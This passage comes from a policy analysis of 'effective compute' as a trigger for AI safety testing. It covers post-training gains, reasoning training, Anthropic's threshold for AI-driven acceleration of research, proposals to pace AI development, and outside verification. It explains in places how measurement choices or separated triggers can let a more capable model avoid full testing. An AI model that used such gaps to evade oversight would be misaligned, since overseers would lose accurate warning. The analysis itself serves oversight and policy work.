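where C is the new model's training compute. With slopes of 0.093 and 0.067, every tenfold increase in compute makes the multiplier about 2.4 times as large. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) draws the same general conclusion, that a change in the exponent gives an increasing advantage to models with more compute.

Part of what looks like steady progress in algorithms may come from using an old discovery at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. Each model uses the same method as the one before but more compute. The multiplier grows by about 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but stays at about 2 when the baseline is an ordinary transformer.

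Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the study to estimate how much of the progress required more compute. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every seven.

Other improvements are harder to classify. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from a mixture of experts, but Forethought cites one study that estimated a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimated a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute, although their estimates of its size differ. The gain from filtering training data may instead shrink as compute grows. One paper that Forethought cites found that filtering helps small training runs but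 that, with enough compute, not filtering at all works best.

A slight difference in slope can mislead a developer that relies on small experiments. If its baseline has a slope of 0.095 and its new recipe has a slope of 0.100, a difference that would be easy to miss, the multiplier would grow about 1.6-fold between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. That is more than the worst-case margin in Anthropic's original policy. Measuring the finished model's loss avoids this error, but the developer still has to extend the reference curve far enough to reach that loss.

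Estimates extrapolated far beyond the experiments can change greatly with the slopes used. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the transformer and LSTM slopes by 25% in either direction, their estimate of the total gain at 2023 levels of compute ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, around a central value of 3,360-fold. Those figures hold the loss fixed at 10^16 FLOP, which is within the range of their experiments. Without that restriction, the estimate ranged from 17-fold to more than two-million-fold. There is good evidence that the gap between LSTMs and transformers widens with scale, but the size of the gap in today's largest models is very uncertain.

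*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that a constant multiplier doesn't fit the evidence, but suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected to have more compute. With a fixed amount of compute, they might have looked for methods that made better use of small runs. If so, the 13-month doubling time underestimates how fast methods would improve under a cap on training compute. Either way, a developer should measure a multiplier at the scale where it intends to use it.

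### Ranges instead of single values

One could conclude that effective compute does not exist as a single number, because a model has one value for each combination of test, weights and baseline, and nothing in the definition determines which is correct. Gundlach and colleagues similarly think that a single measure of training efficiency can describe algorithmic progress only partially. Some of the methods they tested saved almost no compute but made training more stable. Their measurements also leave out innovations such as fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, which changes what the model is useful for without making pre-training more efficient.

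A model's effective compute depends on the choice of benchmark and baseline, but a trigger doesn't need a unique value. It needs to rank models and show roughly how far apart they are. On any single test, changing the baseline can change the distance between two models but not their order, because loss falls as compute rises on every reference curve. When several tests are combined, the order can depend on how the tests are weighted, but only if each model beats the other on at least one test.

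A developer could therefore report the lowest and highest values across a fixed set of tests and reasonable baselines. If one model has 3 to 5 times the effective compute of the last tested model and another has 9 to 20 times, the second is clearly more capable. If the ranges overlap, the developer would have to say that it can't rank the two. If a fourfold increase triggers full testing, the developer could skip the tests only when the whole range is below four. A model that gained 2.5-fold on text and sevenfold on code would then need testing, and nobody would first have to decide how to weight text against code, since any weighted average of the two multiples lies within the range.

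This rule becomes less useful as tests are added, because each one widens the range. With enough tests, almost every new model would reach fourfold on at least one, and the trigger would fire so often that the developer might as well test every model. To be useful, the range has to come from a short list of tests chosen in advance for their relevance to the dangers being assessed.

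## Gains after pre-training: fine-tuning, reasoning training and tools

A developer can choose its tests and baseline in advance and still misjudge a model, because the model can keep improving after pre-training ends. In 2023, these improvements took very little compute. Some developers now spend as much compute on post-training as on pre-training.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced compute-equivalent gain, which they calculate in four steps:

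1. Train a model with compute C, divided as efficiently as possible between model size and data, and measure its performance without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute, this time with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to match the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C to get the compute-equivalent gain.

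They ran no experiments of their own, so they looked for published cases where a small model with a technique beat a larger one without it. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times the compute to train. The compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. These are some of their estimates:

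| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10× |
| Scaffolding that lets the model test and revise its code (LATS) | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80× |
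| Picking the best of 100 answers with a fine-tuned verifier | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and the one-time compute they required was typically under 1% of training compute. But the gain for a single technique varied enormously between tests, and a high figure can be misleading. If extra pre-training barely improves a score, any technique that does improve it will seem equivalent to a huge increase in training compute. When they fitted a simple curve to results on a hard mathematics benchmark, they got a gain of 1.2 million for cleaner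 data combined with majority voting, a figure they didn't believe. They also suspected that these gains, like those in pre-training, don't simply multiply.

Some techniques produce gains that can't be meaningfully expressed as an amount of training compute. A language model on its own can't run a chemistry experiment, however much compute went into training it, so there is no C′ for scaffolding that connects it to laboratory equipment. Researchers can only compare one such system with another.

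Researchers have since applied the method to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* uses the scores of OpenAI's models to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart, o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across several models and tests, the estimated gains are equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, but raised scores by more than five percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning therefore helps more generally than most of the 2023 techniques, though benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers,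 which reasoning models do best.

### Counting improvements in months

Anthropic's six-month rule measured post-training improvements by elapsed time because the company had no metric for them. Its 2025 policy linked to Davidson and colleagues' paper as a guide to the techniques, so Anthropic presumably knew about compute-equivalent gain and thought it too rough. That view would be understandable, since the estimates for one technique ranged from no gain to 3,900.

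A rule that counts months treats every six-month period the same, however much the model improves. Suppose post-training improves a model as much as a 1.3-fold increase in compute would in one half-year, and as much as a tenfold increase would in the next. The rule calls for one full assessment in each period. The first is probably unnecessary. In the second period, if the gain compounds steadily, it passes fourfold after about 3.6 months, but the rule lets the developer wait another 2.4 months before testing.

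Progress can also come in a single release. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared about four months after the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI assumes that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added, and estimates a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 10. If that assumption is right and Anthropic had fully assessed the older model at release, neither of its triggers would have required another full assessment, because too little time would have passed and the pre-trained model would have been the same.

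Keeping the two triggers separate creates another gap. A new model might have three times the effective compute of the last one tested, and five months of post-training progress might add another factor of three. The combined improvement could be ninefold, or somewhat less if the gains overlap, without setting off either trigger.

The calendar rule had two advantages. A date is much harder to dispute than a benchmark score, and the rule covered existing models, which can become more capable when someone builds better tools for them. It was a sensible backstop but a poor substitute for measuring how much models had improved.

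### Reasoning training

Reinforcement learning for reasoning uses problems whose answers can be checked, such as those in mathematics and programming. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a checker marks them right or wrong, and training makes the reasoning behind the right ones more likely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early example, scored 10% on the AIME mathematics competition at the start of training and 71% after 8,000 steps.

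In *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, Epoch AI argues that post-training often adds more ability per FLOP than pre-training does. It compares GPT-4o, which scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on the hardest MATH problems, with o1 at its highest setting, which scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. If OpenAI had used that compute for more pre-training instead, the scores would barely have changed.

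Matching the ninefold gain on GPQA Diamond through pre-training alone would have taken roughly eight times GPT-4o's original compute on top of the original run. If reasoning training took a tenth of that original compute, each reasoning FLOP did as much as 80 pre-training FLOP. But part of the gain came from longer answers. Epoch AI's comparison of Claude models suggests that training and longer answers contribute about equally. If the gain is split equally on a logarithmic scale, training alone accounts for a threefold gain, and each reasoning FLOP did as much as 20 pre-training FLOP.

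Adding pre-training and reasoning-training FLOP together can therefore rank models in the wrong order. Suppose model A uses 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and no reasoning training. Model B is pre-trained the same way with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, then gets 5 × 10^23 FLOP of reasoning training. B's total is about half of A's. But if reasoning training makes B perform as well as a model with nine times its pre-training compute, B is equivalent to a model pre-trained with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 4.5 times as much as A.

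The value of a reasoning FLOP relative to an ordinary one isn't constant, so a developer can't fix this by counting each as 20 or 80 ordinary ones. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with up to a billion parameters on chess games, then used reinforcement learning to improve them at chess puzzles. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added about the same number of points until scores began to level off. If going from 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP adds ten points, the next ten points take another 9 × 10^19 FLOP, so each FLOP adds a tenth as much. Models pre-trained on more games improved faster, and the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as budgets grew. A language model trained on mathematics showed a similar dependence on pre-training, so the result is less likely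 to be peculiar to chess.

The value of reasoning training also depends on how many attempts the test allows. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning clearly improved the chance of solving a puzzle on the first try. When only one of 16 tries had to succeed, reinforcement learning did little for the larger models, and additional pre-training often helped more. A compute-equivalent gain measured on single attempts could therefore be far too high for someone who can try repeatedly and tell which attempt worked, as many attackers can.

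In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was rising about tenfold every three to five months. A tenfold rise every four months is 1,000-fold a year. By comparison, Epoch AI now estimates that total training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At those rates, reasoning training that started at 10% of pre-training compute would overtake pre-training in about five months, and after that it could grow only about as fast as the total budget.

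Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pre-trained model, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pre-training. We can't infer the largest developers' practices from one specialised coding model, but *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) also attributes major recent gains to more compute for reinforcement learning.

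The amount of compute used in a particular run can be uncertain. Epoch AI put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 20% of its pre-training compute, while *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives 3.75%, based on 100,000 chip-hours. Adjusting for utilisation would widen the gap. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips run at 5–20% of top speed during reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pre-training, so the share of FLOP would be even smaller than the share of chip-hours. The figure of about 20% given earlier for DeepSeek-R1 may therefore be too high.

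A measure limited to pre-training doesn't count any of these gains. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model. During that training, the model's score on a coding benchmark rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Under Anthropic's 2025 definition, the model's effective compute would have been the same before and after the training.

### More computation per answer

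Reasoning models perform better partly because they use more computation on each question. A model that writes 64,000 tokens before answering uses at least 32 times the computation of one that writes 2,000. Epoch AI found that versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with larger token budgets tended to have larger compute-equivalent gains. All the versions had the same trained parameters, so one model had several levels of performance.

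In OpenAI's published charts for o1, the model's score on AIME rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the computation per answer, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the reinforcement learning. Ord concludes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching a 100-fold increase in computation per answer typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions that figure because the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and because training methods have probably improved since. These doubts seem justified, but they concern the returns to training, and the charts still leave little doubt that a model's score depends heavily on the computation it uses per answer.

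Its effective compute therefore depends on that budget too. Suppose that every tenfold increase in the reference recipe's training compute raises the log-odds of a benchmark score by 0.8. A developer gives the last tested model and a new one the same questions under two token budgets:

| | 2,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last tested model | 40% | 50% |
| New model | 50% | 70% |
| Rise in effective compute | 3.2× | 11× |

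The new model is below a fourfold trigger on the small budget and far above it on the large one. If the developer had tested the old model with 2,000 tokens and the new one with 64,000, the rise would be 37-fold. None of these figures is a measurement error. The developer needs to state the budget with the result, and to use the same budget for both models to find out how much the model itself has improved.

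There is no obvious maximum budget for a test. In one case that Davidson and colleagues examined, a 300-million-parameter coding model given a million attempts per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter model given 1,000, although the larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train. A developer could set the budget at the most a realistic attacker would spend, but that amount buys more each year. In April 2025, o4-mini took about 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while in December GPT-5.2 took about 5 million. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years, so a test with a $1,000 limit could miss an ability that many people would soon be able to afford.

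### Widening the measure or restricting it

One solution is to measure the effective compute of the best system anyone can build from a model, including fine-tuning, tools and a large token budget. The developer would compare this system with a reference curve made from post-trained models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) could be a starting point for that curve. It estimates the high end of performance that post-trained models reach for a given amount of pre-training compute, and finds that this limit rises fairly consistently with compute. The gap between pre-trained and post-trained models varies by task, so the developer would need a separate curve for each kind of ability.

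A wider measure would capture the abilities that matter for safety, but it would lose much of the convenience of effective compute. Pre-training loss is easy to check throughout a run, while finding the best prompts, tools and fine-tuning for a half-trained model takes skilled work. The result is also only a lower bound, because someone may later find a better technique. The reference recipe would need its own post-training, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* finds no clear standard for this. Without tools, the reference models might score zero on some tasks, making the new model's effective compute meaningless, but if they received every new tool, the measure would no longer count the improvement that tools bring.

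The alternative is to restrict effective compute to pre-training, as Anthropic did, and track everything else separately. This keeps the measure well defined and easy to calculate. It also keeps some predictive value, since models with lower pre-training loss did better after reinforcement learning in Shen and colleagues' experiments. Rush reports the same for a commercial coding model in *A technical report on Composer 2*. But the prediction holds for a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, and developers have been increasing that amount rapidly.

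Restricting the measure seems better during pre-training, when the developer mainly needs an early warning. The separate track should then respond to changes in post-training rather than to the date. A developer could run the full tests whenever it had increased reinforcement learning tenfold on the same base model, or whenever scores on a fixed set of tests, at a fixed token budget, had risen as much as they would from a fourfold increase in pre-training. The six-month limit could stay to catch anything those checks missed, including new tools built outside the company.

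## Effective compute as a measure of how fast AI is advancing

Effective compute can also measure how fast AI advances from year to year. If AI systems took over much of AI research, progress might speed up sharply, and developers could run out of time to prepare safeguards. Anthropic therefore made a doubling of the pace of progress one of its danger thresholds. In November 2026, it decided that it had met that threshold, although it based the decision on the models it expected to build.

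### The 2025 threshold

Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic defined the higher level, AI R&D-5, as a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning that the effective training compute of the world's most capable model rose, or was projected to rise, as much in one year as it had in two years, on average, between early 2018 and early 2024.

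To estimate how much effective compute grows in an average year, Anthropic multiplied three growth rates: 4.2-fold for training compute, 2.8-fold for algorithms and threefold for post-training. The result is about 35-fold growth per year. Over two years, that compounds to 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

The 1,000-fold threshold was only a rough guide. The first two rates came from published research, but the third was an "informal estimate" of post-training gains, which Anthropic left out of effective compute elsewhere in the same policy. Leaving them out here too would reduce the yearly rise to about 12-fold and the threshold to about 140-fold. The rate for algorithms was also uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval from *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a threshold between about 500-fold and 6,300-fold.

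The numerical test also applied regardless of what had caused the rise. A company could have crossed the threshold by buying far more chips, even if AI had contributed nothing to its research.

### What doubling the pace means

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced these figures with a simpler example. If training compute grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold, which Anthropic calls a 9x "effective scaleup". At double that pace, effective compute would grow about 81-fold in a year.

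The figure is 81 and not 18 because growth compounds. Two years of ninefold growth give 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer that achieves an 81-fold rise in one year has made two years of progress. In general,

change in pace = ln(new yearly multiple) ÷ ln(old yearly multiple)

An 18-fold rise would be only about 1.3 times the old pace, since ln 18 ÷ ln 9 is about 1.3.

Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not double the overall pace of progress, because half of the progress in Anthropic's example comes from larger training runs, which depend on chips, electricity and money. If twice as much research doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, from threefold to ninefold a year, effective compute would grow 27-fold a year, which is 1.5 times the old pace. The gain might be smaller still, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and may spend the time they save waiting for results.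 To double the overall pace without faster growth in training compute, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold a year, three times their old pace.

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that AI raises employees' productivity much more than it speeds up AI progress. METR, the evaluation organisation, studied the company's research for 11 weeks in 2026. Employees with access to its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. However, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved only about twice as fast over the past year as before. The productivity figure came from informal polls and interviews, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. But even a fourfold productivity gain would be well above the increase in the pace of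 progress.

### How the conditions changed in 2026

In version 3.0, Anthropic referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress in capabilities.

Version 3.1 also changed the baseline and added a condition about the cause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) revised both in July.

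| Version | Pace to be doubled | Role of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | The average for 2018–2024 | Not part of the numerical test |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The pace expected without significant AI contributions | Automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and the trend could lead to further acceleration |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The pace expected without significant AI contributions, and also the fastest extended pace observed without them | Automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and further acceleration seems likely |

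An "extended" pace is one that lasted at least three model generations, so a brief burst of progress can't set the baseline. Anthropic did not set a minimum length for the faster pace compared with it. The company can also treat the threshold as met if it expects such a pace but has not yet observed it. Separately, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

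The July revision addressed a case, raised in discussion, in which AI only keeps progress at its earlier pace. Suppose chips became scarce, and effective compute grew ninefold a year with AI systems doing research but would have grown only threefold without them. AI would have doubled the pace, since ln 9 ÷ ln 3 is 2, and version 3.1 could have counted this as crossing the threshold. Version 3.4 would not count it if the company had previously sustained ninefold growth without much help from AI. Anthropic reasoned that a steady pace might continue without accelerating, and that the threshold was meant to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate.

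That reasoning is defensible, and a past rate is easier to establish than a hypothetical one. But the revision also made the threshold harder to cross. A company in the case above would already depend heavily on AI for its research, which carries risks even if progress isn't speeding up. Anthropic's measure of acceleration would not detect those risks, though its separate threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work might cover them.

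Crossing the threshold also has less definite consequences than it once did. In 2025, Anthropic promised that before training or deploying a model that reached AI R&D-5, it would have at least enough security to protect its models from theft by governments. As of 2026, it recommends roughly that level of security for the whole industry but doesn't promise to achieve it alone. Its own plans include ambitious security research, detailed logs of AI development, and outside review of its Risk Reports.

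### Testing for acceleration with an index

By early 2026, Anthropic's tests of autonomous research ability had become too easy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The company used a trend line to measure the pace of progress.

Anthropic explained the threshold in terms of effective compute but checked it with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, says the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. The company plots the scores of its leading models over time, chooses an earlier model as a breakpoint, and fits one straight line before it and another after it. It then divides the slope of the later line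 by the slope of the earlier one to see how much the pace has changed. A ratio of 2 would mean that the pace had doubled.

This ratio can stand in for effective compute if the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, as Ho and colleagues assumed for their own index. If 10 points correspond to ninefold growth in effective compute, 20 points correspond to 81-fold growth, and if 10 points correspond to 35-fold growth, 20 correspond to 1,225-fold. The pace has doubled in both cases, so Anthropic doesn't need to know the conversion rate. But the rate must be the same for old and new models. If newer benchmarks stretched the top of the scale, the line would steepen even with no acceleration.

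In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to eight of its leading models up to Opus 4.6 and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or roughly five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above it, within the margin of error. This is weak evidence that Mythos Preview hadn't sped up later work, because Opus 4.7 was the less capable of the two models and so is a poor measure of how fast Anthropic's best models were improving.

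A single strong model can make a temporary jump look like a lasting change in pace. Suppose a model appears four months after the breakpoint and is 5.8 points above the old trend. The trend would have added about 4.5 points in that time, but the actual gain is 10.3, so the new slope seems to be 2.3 times the old one. If progress then returns to its old pace, that ratio falls to 1.4 by the end of the first year. Anthropic would need several more leading models to tell a jump from a lasting acceleration.

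Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, concludes that the model did not advance the frontier. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and did not cross the threshold for acceleration caused by AI.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Anthropic estimated in September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, that progress had sped up at least 1.5-fold. From a baseline of ninefold growth a year, that would mean at least 27-fold growth a year, while a doubling of the pace would require 81-fold. The estimate had risen to about 1.7-fold by the system card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller systems. These figures don't establish a sustained doubling, but the first is a lower bound, so it doesn't rule one out.

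### The November decision

METR reported on 5 November that scores on Anthropic's index had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate included internal models that Anthropic hadn't released, and thezvi attributes most of the increase from the earlier estimate of 1.7 to them. With public models alone, one could still argue that scores jumped once, at Mythos, and that the pace otherwise changed little.

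METR's range is wide. If the old pace was ninefold growth a year, the new one is about 65-fold, but it could be anywhere from 27-fold to 470-fold. A doubling of the pace, which would mean 81-fold growth a year, is well within that range. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, concluded from the report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

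Anthropic reached a similar conclusion over the following days. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had warned in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic announced in a second amendment on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

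As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where Anthropic's research is heading. They also show why testing for acceleration in system cards is awkward, since a rate of progress can be measured only across a series of models. Anthropic was right to consider the whole series and its plans for the next models, because waiting for certainty would have defeated the purpose of an early warning.

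### Errors, causes and delays

Measuring a rate of progress requires two estimates of effective compute, and measuring a change in that rate requires at least three. Suppose effective compute grows ninefold in each of two years, but the developer's estimate for each model may be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the developer overestimates the first and last models and underestimates the middle one, it will measure a fourfold rise in the first year and a 20-fold rise in the second. The pace, in orders of magnitude per year, will seem to have increased 2.2-fold although it hasn't changed. If the pace really doubles and all three errors are reversed, the developer will measure only a 1.2-fold increase.

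These are worst cases, and fitting a line through many models averages out some of the error, though less so after a recent breakpoint, where there are always few models. An error in the baseline for acceleration also affects every later comparison with it, whereas each full round of safety tests reset the fourfold trigger.

Measuring over a longer period gives a more reliable estimate of the pace. With the same errors and ninefold yearly growth, a measurement over six months could put the pace between about 0.3 and 1.7 times its true value. Over two years, the range narrows to between 0.8 and 1.2. By then, however, a developer whose pace had doubled would have increased its effective compute more than 6,000-fold.

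Even a perfect measurement of effective compute wouldn't show why it rose. A developer knows how much training compute it used, so it can tell fairly easily whether an 81-fold rise came mainly from more compute or from better algorithms. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and that METR attributed most of it to AI.

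It is harder to tell what made the algorithms better. A company may have hired more researchers, given them more chips for experiments, or discovered that an existing method works unusually well in large training runs. The clearest test would be to carry out the same research for a year without AI tools, which no leading developer is likely to do. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's work (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic's policy only requires it to be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, which seems a sensible standard for a warning when the cause is so hard to establish.

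The warning may still have come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced its decision almost four months after that date. At 81-fold growth a year, effective compute would have risen about fourfold in that time, an increase that once required a full round of safety tests. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic has acknowledged in its prospectus that it did not always recognise a significant acceleration at once and might fail to do so again.

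### Proposals to limit the pace

If growth in effective compute can show that AI is advancing too fast, a government could in principle cap that growth. The idea of slowing AI research gained support in July 2026, when, according to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to prepare to "pace" the automation of that research. But the most detailed proposals that followed rely on limits other than a cap on effective compute.

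AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options:

- The government temporarily bans companies from improving their most capable models.
- Companies must use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, most of which they would have to publish.
- Companies may only use AI models to help with AI research if those models finished training at least nine months earlier.
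- Outside assessors estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government sets a maximum, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month.

The percentages and the nine-month delay are tentative suggestions. Under the second option, auditors would check how companies used their chips, while the government measured capabilities with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index and adjusted the required shares. This option comes closest to regulating effective compute, although the government would use the index to help set the limits rather than cap the index itself. AI Futures Project also mentions a capability ceiling on the models used for AI research, but considers it more complicated than an age limit.

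The age limit would hold companies back more when progress was faster, even though nobody would have to calculate effective compute to enforce it. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a model trained nine months ago has about a fifth of the effective compute of a new one. If it grows 81-fold a year, the older model has one twenty-seventh.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose first defining thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, so they recommend preparing for it without yet committing.

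A direct cap on effective compute growth would be hard to administer. Suppose the government allowed effective compute to grow ninefold a year. A company whose algorithms became three times as efficient could also triple its training compute. If AI researchers made its algorithms 27 times as efficient, it would have to cut its training compute to a third of the previous year's level. The company would need to know the efficiency gain before starting a training run, but effective compute can only be measured reliably once there is a model to test. Limits on how a company uses its chips, or on the age of its research tools, are less closely tied to the pace of progress, but the company can know in advance whether it is following them.

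## What an outsider can and cannot check

METR studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks before reporting how fast the company's models were improving. Most outsiders have only the finished models and whatever the developer chooses to publish. Suppose a developer announces that its new model has 3.2 times the effective compute of the last one it fully tested, and so doesn't need full testing. An outsider has almost no way to tell whether the right figure is 3.2 or 5. Raw FLOP is easier to check, because chips and electricity leave records that the developer doesn't control.

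### What it takes to reproduce a figure

To reproduce the 3.2-fold figure, a checker would measure both models' losses on the developer's test text and use the reference curve to convert the difference into compute. If the developer combined several tests, the checker would also need the weight given to each.

Suppose the new model's reducible loss is 10.7% lower than the old one's. With a slope of 0.097, as in the earlier examples, that is a 3.2-fold rise in effective compute, but with a slope of 0.080 it is a 4.1-fold rise, enough to set off a fourfold trigger. A checker who had both models and all the test text, but not the curve, couldn't tell whether the developer should have run its tests.

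| Evidence | Who holds it | Published? | Likely reason for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw FLOP | The developer, and partly its cloud provider | Sometimes, as with Llama 3.1 405B | Shows the size and cost of the training run |
| Reference recipe | The developer | In academic papers, but Anthropic's 2025 policy named no baseline | Contains methods and data that rivals could copy |
| Fitted curve | The developer | In academic papers, for other recipes | Shows how much a larger run would gain |
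| Test data | The developer | Anthropic gave only examples of subject areas | Models may end up training on published text |
| Weight of each test | The developer | Anthropic's 2025 policy gave none | Shows priorities, or the developer hasn't settled them |
| Exact models measured | The developer | Customers can use released models, but rarely half-trained ones | Others could copy the weights |

The checker doesn't need the new model's raw FLOP count to calculate effective compute, because the calculation uses only losses and the curve. But the count helps test whether a claim is plausible. If a developer used eight times as much training compute as before and claimed only a 3.2-fold rise in effective compute, its methods would have to be 2.5 times less efficient than before. A failed run could explain the drop, but the checker would have good reason to ask the developer about it.

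The recipe is probably the hardest item to hand over, because it includes the training data. Anthropic describes the data behind its Claude 4 models as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, non-public data from other companies, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who agreed to share them, and material it generated itself. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a university project that grades developers on disclosure, gives the company credit for this description. The description identifies the types of sources, but nobody could rebuild the dataset from it.

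The case for secrecy is stronger for some items than for others. A reference recipe that is several years old has much less commercial value than the current one. Developers have a better reason to keep their test text private, because once a model has trained on a text, a low loss on it is weak evidence of the model's ability.

### Estimating raw FLOP from outside

Heim and Koessler rate training compute as highly verifiable by outsiders, partly because cloud providers have records of it. They rate effective compute as moderately verifiable, the same as loss and tests of capability. That second rating seems generous, since a checker needs the test results and the private curve as well. They also warn that outsiders may struggle to assess effective compute accurately, because they have limited access to models and no standard method.

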